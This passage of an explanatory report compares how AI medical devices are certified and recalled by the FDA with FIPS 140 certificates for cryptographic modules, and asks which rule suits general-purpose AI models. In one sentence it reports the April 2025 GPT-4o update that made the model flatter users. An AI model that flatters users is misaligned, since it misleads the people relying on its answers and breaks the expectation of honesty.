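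Other explanations are still possible. Lee and colleagues relied on public summaries, so they would count a device as having no validation if its maker tested it but didn't report the test. Twenty-seven recalls concerned physical or biochemical hazards, which a test of the software's accuracy would not have revealed. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch early, but the companies' devices may also have more users to notice and report faults.

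A newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link. It followed 903 devices authorised up to August 2024, of which 43 were recalled, typically after about 15 months. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with published studies, but the plausible range, 0.84 to 3.52, includes no difference. Ren and colleagues conclude that missing evidence is associated with more recalls, but their data support this only tentatively. They also estimated more recalls among devices that people had used incorrectly, though that range also just included no difference.

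A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the agency "is not able to confirm" the first study's figures but remained committed to safe and effective devices. In January 2025, the FDA had published draft guidance on the evidence that makers of AI devices should supply. It has also refused to exempt software that helps radiologists spot abnormalities from 510(k) review, according to *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*.

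AdvaMed, the makers' trade association, defended the system in its *AI Policy Roadmap* (2025), published before the recall study. The roadmap describes FDA review as a rigorous assessment that considers data quality, bias and performance in the intended patients, and says oversight continues after sale through reports of harm and quality-control rules. Recalls are partly a sign that this later oversight works. But that oversight finds faults only after hospitals have started using a device, and an early buyer who took authorisation as proof of clinical testing would have been wrong about many devices.

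Lee and colleagues propose either prospective testing before sale or a clearance that lapses unless the maker supplies confirming data. The second option would get a promising device to patients sooner.

### When the patients change instead

An AI medical device can gradually lose accuracy even if its model never changes. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* lists changes in patients, medical practice and measuring conditions as reasons. It also notes that an update can count as a substantial modification under current European rules, and that the cost of reassessment often leads makers to sell devices that never change.

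Fibresolve's figures show how large the effect might be. Among the 300 study patients, 28% had the disease, and a positive result from version 2 was right 59% of the time. If a hospital used it on a broader group in which only 10% had the disease, and its error rates stayed the same, it would correctly flag about 45 of every 1,000 patients and wrongly flag 108. A positive result would then be right only 29% of the time, even though the authorisation would still be valid and the version number would match.

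Recall figures are a poor measure of this kind of decline, since a slow loss of accuracy at one hospital may never lead to a recall. The hospital could detect the loss by comparing a sample of the device's answers with later diagnoses.

### Does an FDA label change what people do?

Patients do respond to FDA approval, at least in hypothetical cases. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 US adults to imagine that an AI model would diagnose a rash from a photograph. Each person chose between two visits, six times over, while the researchers varied the details at random:

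| Feature of the visit | Rise in the chance of choosing it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist, rather than worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| Clinician present | 18.4 |
| AI trained on representative data, rather than no information | 11.9 |
| FDA approval | 11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known hospital group | 11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | 7.8 |

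Participants gave weight to FDA approval even though they saw how well the AI performed. This could be reasonable if they thought approval covered something else, such as safety. A certificate from a respected private hospital worked equally well, so the effect was not specific to government approval.

A smaller experiment comes closer to measuring complacency. Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, showed 340 US patients labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. When a label mentioned regulatory approval, the odds that participants would doubt the device and want a second opinion fell by about 37%. This is some evidence that a mark can make people less likely to seek a further check. But because the app was imaginary, participants did not have to decide whether to pay for another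 appointment.

There is less evidence about doctors' reliance, which matters more because they are usually the ones who can overrule a device. *Autonomous artificial intelligence in pediatric radiology* describes a survey about what made people trust AI, given to users of BoneXpert, which estimates the age of children's bones from X-rays. Clinical data was the most common answer, chosen by 71%, while 48% chose regulatory clearance, in this case the European CE mark. Radiologists whose departments had done their own tests of BoneXpert were also more likely to keep reviewing the X-rays themselves. Testing a product may make people more careful with it, or careful departments may do both.

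### Certificates for one exact version

Cryptographic software has the opposite problem, because its approval can end with the first update. US and Canadian federal agencies protect sensitive data with cryptographic modules that meet the FIPS 140 standard. A module is the part of a product that does the encryption, such as a software library in an operating system. The vendor pays an independent laboratory to test the module, and a programme that NIST runs with Canada reviews the laboratory's report before granting a certificate.

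*FIPS 140-3*, a guide from the security company Keyfactor, advises buyers to check that the certificate matches the exact version they have installed, "not just the product family".

Suppose researchers find that version 2.1 of a certified module has a flaw that lets attackers read protected data. The vendor fixes it within a week and releases version 2.2. The new version is safer but not yet certified, so an agency must either keep the flawed version or install an uncertified one. Vendors can reduce the problem by keeping the module small, because patches to the rest of the product don't affect the certificate.

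Review of a cryptographic module can take a long time. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that one module, the software in a family of Fortinet wireless access points, had been in the review queue for at least 348 days. It waited 183 days for a reviewer, then spent 111 days in a stage called coordination, and most recently the reviewers and the laboratory had been exchanging comments. NIST's *Modules In Process List* states that the programme assigns reports "as resources become available", and that any delay may be due to the programme, the laboratory or the vendor.

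This is one case and may not be typical. It also leaves out the laboratory's testing, which comes first. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2026) shows 233 modules listed as under test in June 2026, at least one of which had been listed since August 2024.

A rough calculation shows why waiting can be the worse choice. If attackers have a 1% chance each week of exploiting the flaw, an agency that keeps the certified version for 50 weeks, about as long as the Fortinet module had waited, has a 39% chance of an attack. If the patch has a 2% chance of introducing an equally serious flaw, installing it at once is clearly safer. An official may still prefer to wait if an auditor will punish him for a missing certificate but not for an attack on a certified product.

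The government has tried to reduce this conflict. In 2025 FedRAMP, the federal cloud programme, adopted a policy that favours prompt patching, even when the updated module is not yet certified. For patches that fix published vulnerabilities, NIST has a shorter procedure in which the laboratory retests only what the change affects. NIST has also automated the tests of encryption algorithms and is working with vendors and laboratories to automate more of the review. The Fortinet case suggests that certification is still slow.

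### What happened in September 2026

Certificates also lost their status when the standard changed. NIST approved a new version, FIPS 140-3, in 2019 and had stopped accepting modules under the old one, FIPS 140-2, by April 2022, according to a timeline from Encryption Consulting. Under NIST's transition rules, the remaining old certificates moved to a "Historical" list after 21 September 2026, and agencies may keep using those modules only in existing systems.

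The change mainly affects purchases. AMP Inc.'s *FIPS 140-2 Expiration Date* explains that the software did not stop working or become less secure overnight. In *What Happens on September 21, 2026?*, Gervis (2025) warned vendors that they could no longer use an old certificate to support new federal sales, while a new one lasts five years. Allison's *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* says defence contractors may also find it harder to satisfy auditors. All three sources come from companies that sell related products or services and so had a reason to stress the urgency.

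An in-between status could be useful for AI, because a certifier might hesitate to withdraw a mark from a model that many hospitals depend on. The certifier could use a status like "Historical" to tell new buyers immediately not to adopt the model, while giving existing users time to switch. This status would suit an old model whose tests were out of date, but not one with a dangerous fault.

### Which rule suits a general-purpose model?

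| | FDA change plan | FIPS 140 certificate |
|---|---|---|
| What the approval covers | The device and a list of future changes | One exact version |
| Who tests a routine update | The maker | A laboratory, with official review |
| Wait for the update | As long as the maker's tests take | Months, and sometimes about a year |
| Main danger | The maker strays from the plan, or its tests miss a fault | Buyers keep a version with a known flaw |

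A change plan suits the pace of AI better. OpenAI has recently put out a release or update every three weeks. At that rate, it would put out about 17 more while waiting 348 days for a certificate. The wait would also delay urgent fixes.

But the plan works for Fibresolve because the software answers one question and doctors can later find out whether it was right. A general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to write a complete list of pass marks. The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users would probably have passed a plan based on OpenAI's tests at the time. An FDA plan also does not permit new uses or "unrestricted model replacement", according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*. A developer's switch from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 is much closer to model replacement than to a change listed in a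 plan.

A rule for these models might therefore borrow from both programmes. The certifier would approve a dated version and, in advance, a short list of permitted changes, such as stricter filters or a return to an earlier approved version. A new model would need a new approval. The list could include minor retraining if the developer had to compare every result with the version the certifier tested, as Fibresolve's developers did.

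Even a short list works only if the developer complies with it. In the first section's example, a marked model has an 83% chance of being good after ten changes if each change carries a 0.5% risk of spoiling it. If one change in five secretly goes beyond the plan and carries a 5% risk, the chance falls to 76%. The FDA can go to court over a breach, but a voluntary AI scheme may have no penalty except removing the mark. Inspectors would at least need the right to compare the developer's update records with the versions it served to customers.

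Change plans suit a product with one purpose, such as software that summarises X-ray reports, better than the general-purpose model inside it. But the company that sells the product may not control that model. If the model's supplier changes it without notice, the seller breaches its own change plan. To prevent this, the seller would need a contract that guaranteed a fixed version and gave it time to test the next one.

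Both programmes are also better at detecting changes in a product than changes in how people use it. A certified encryption module can't protect data that an application sends unencrypted, and an authorised scanner tool can mislead doctors who use it on patients unlike those it was tested on. A hospital would have to repeat its own tests when it started treating a new group of patients, even if the supplier had changed nothing.
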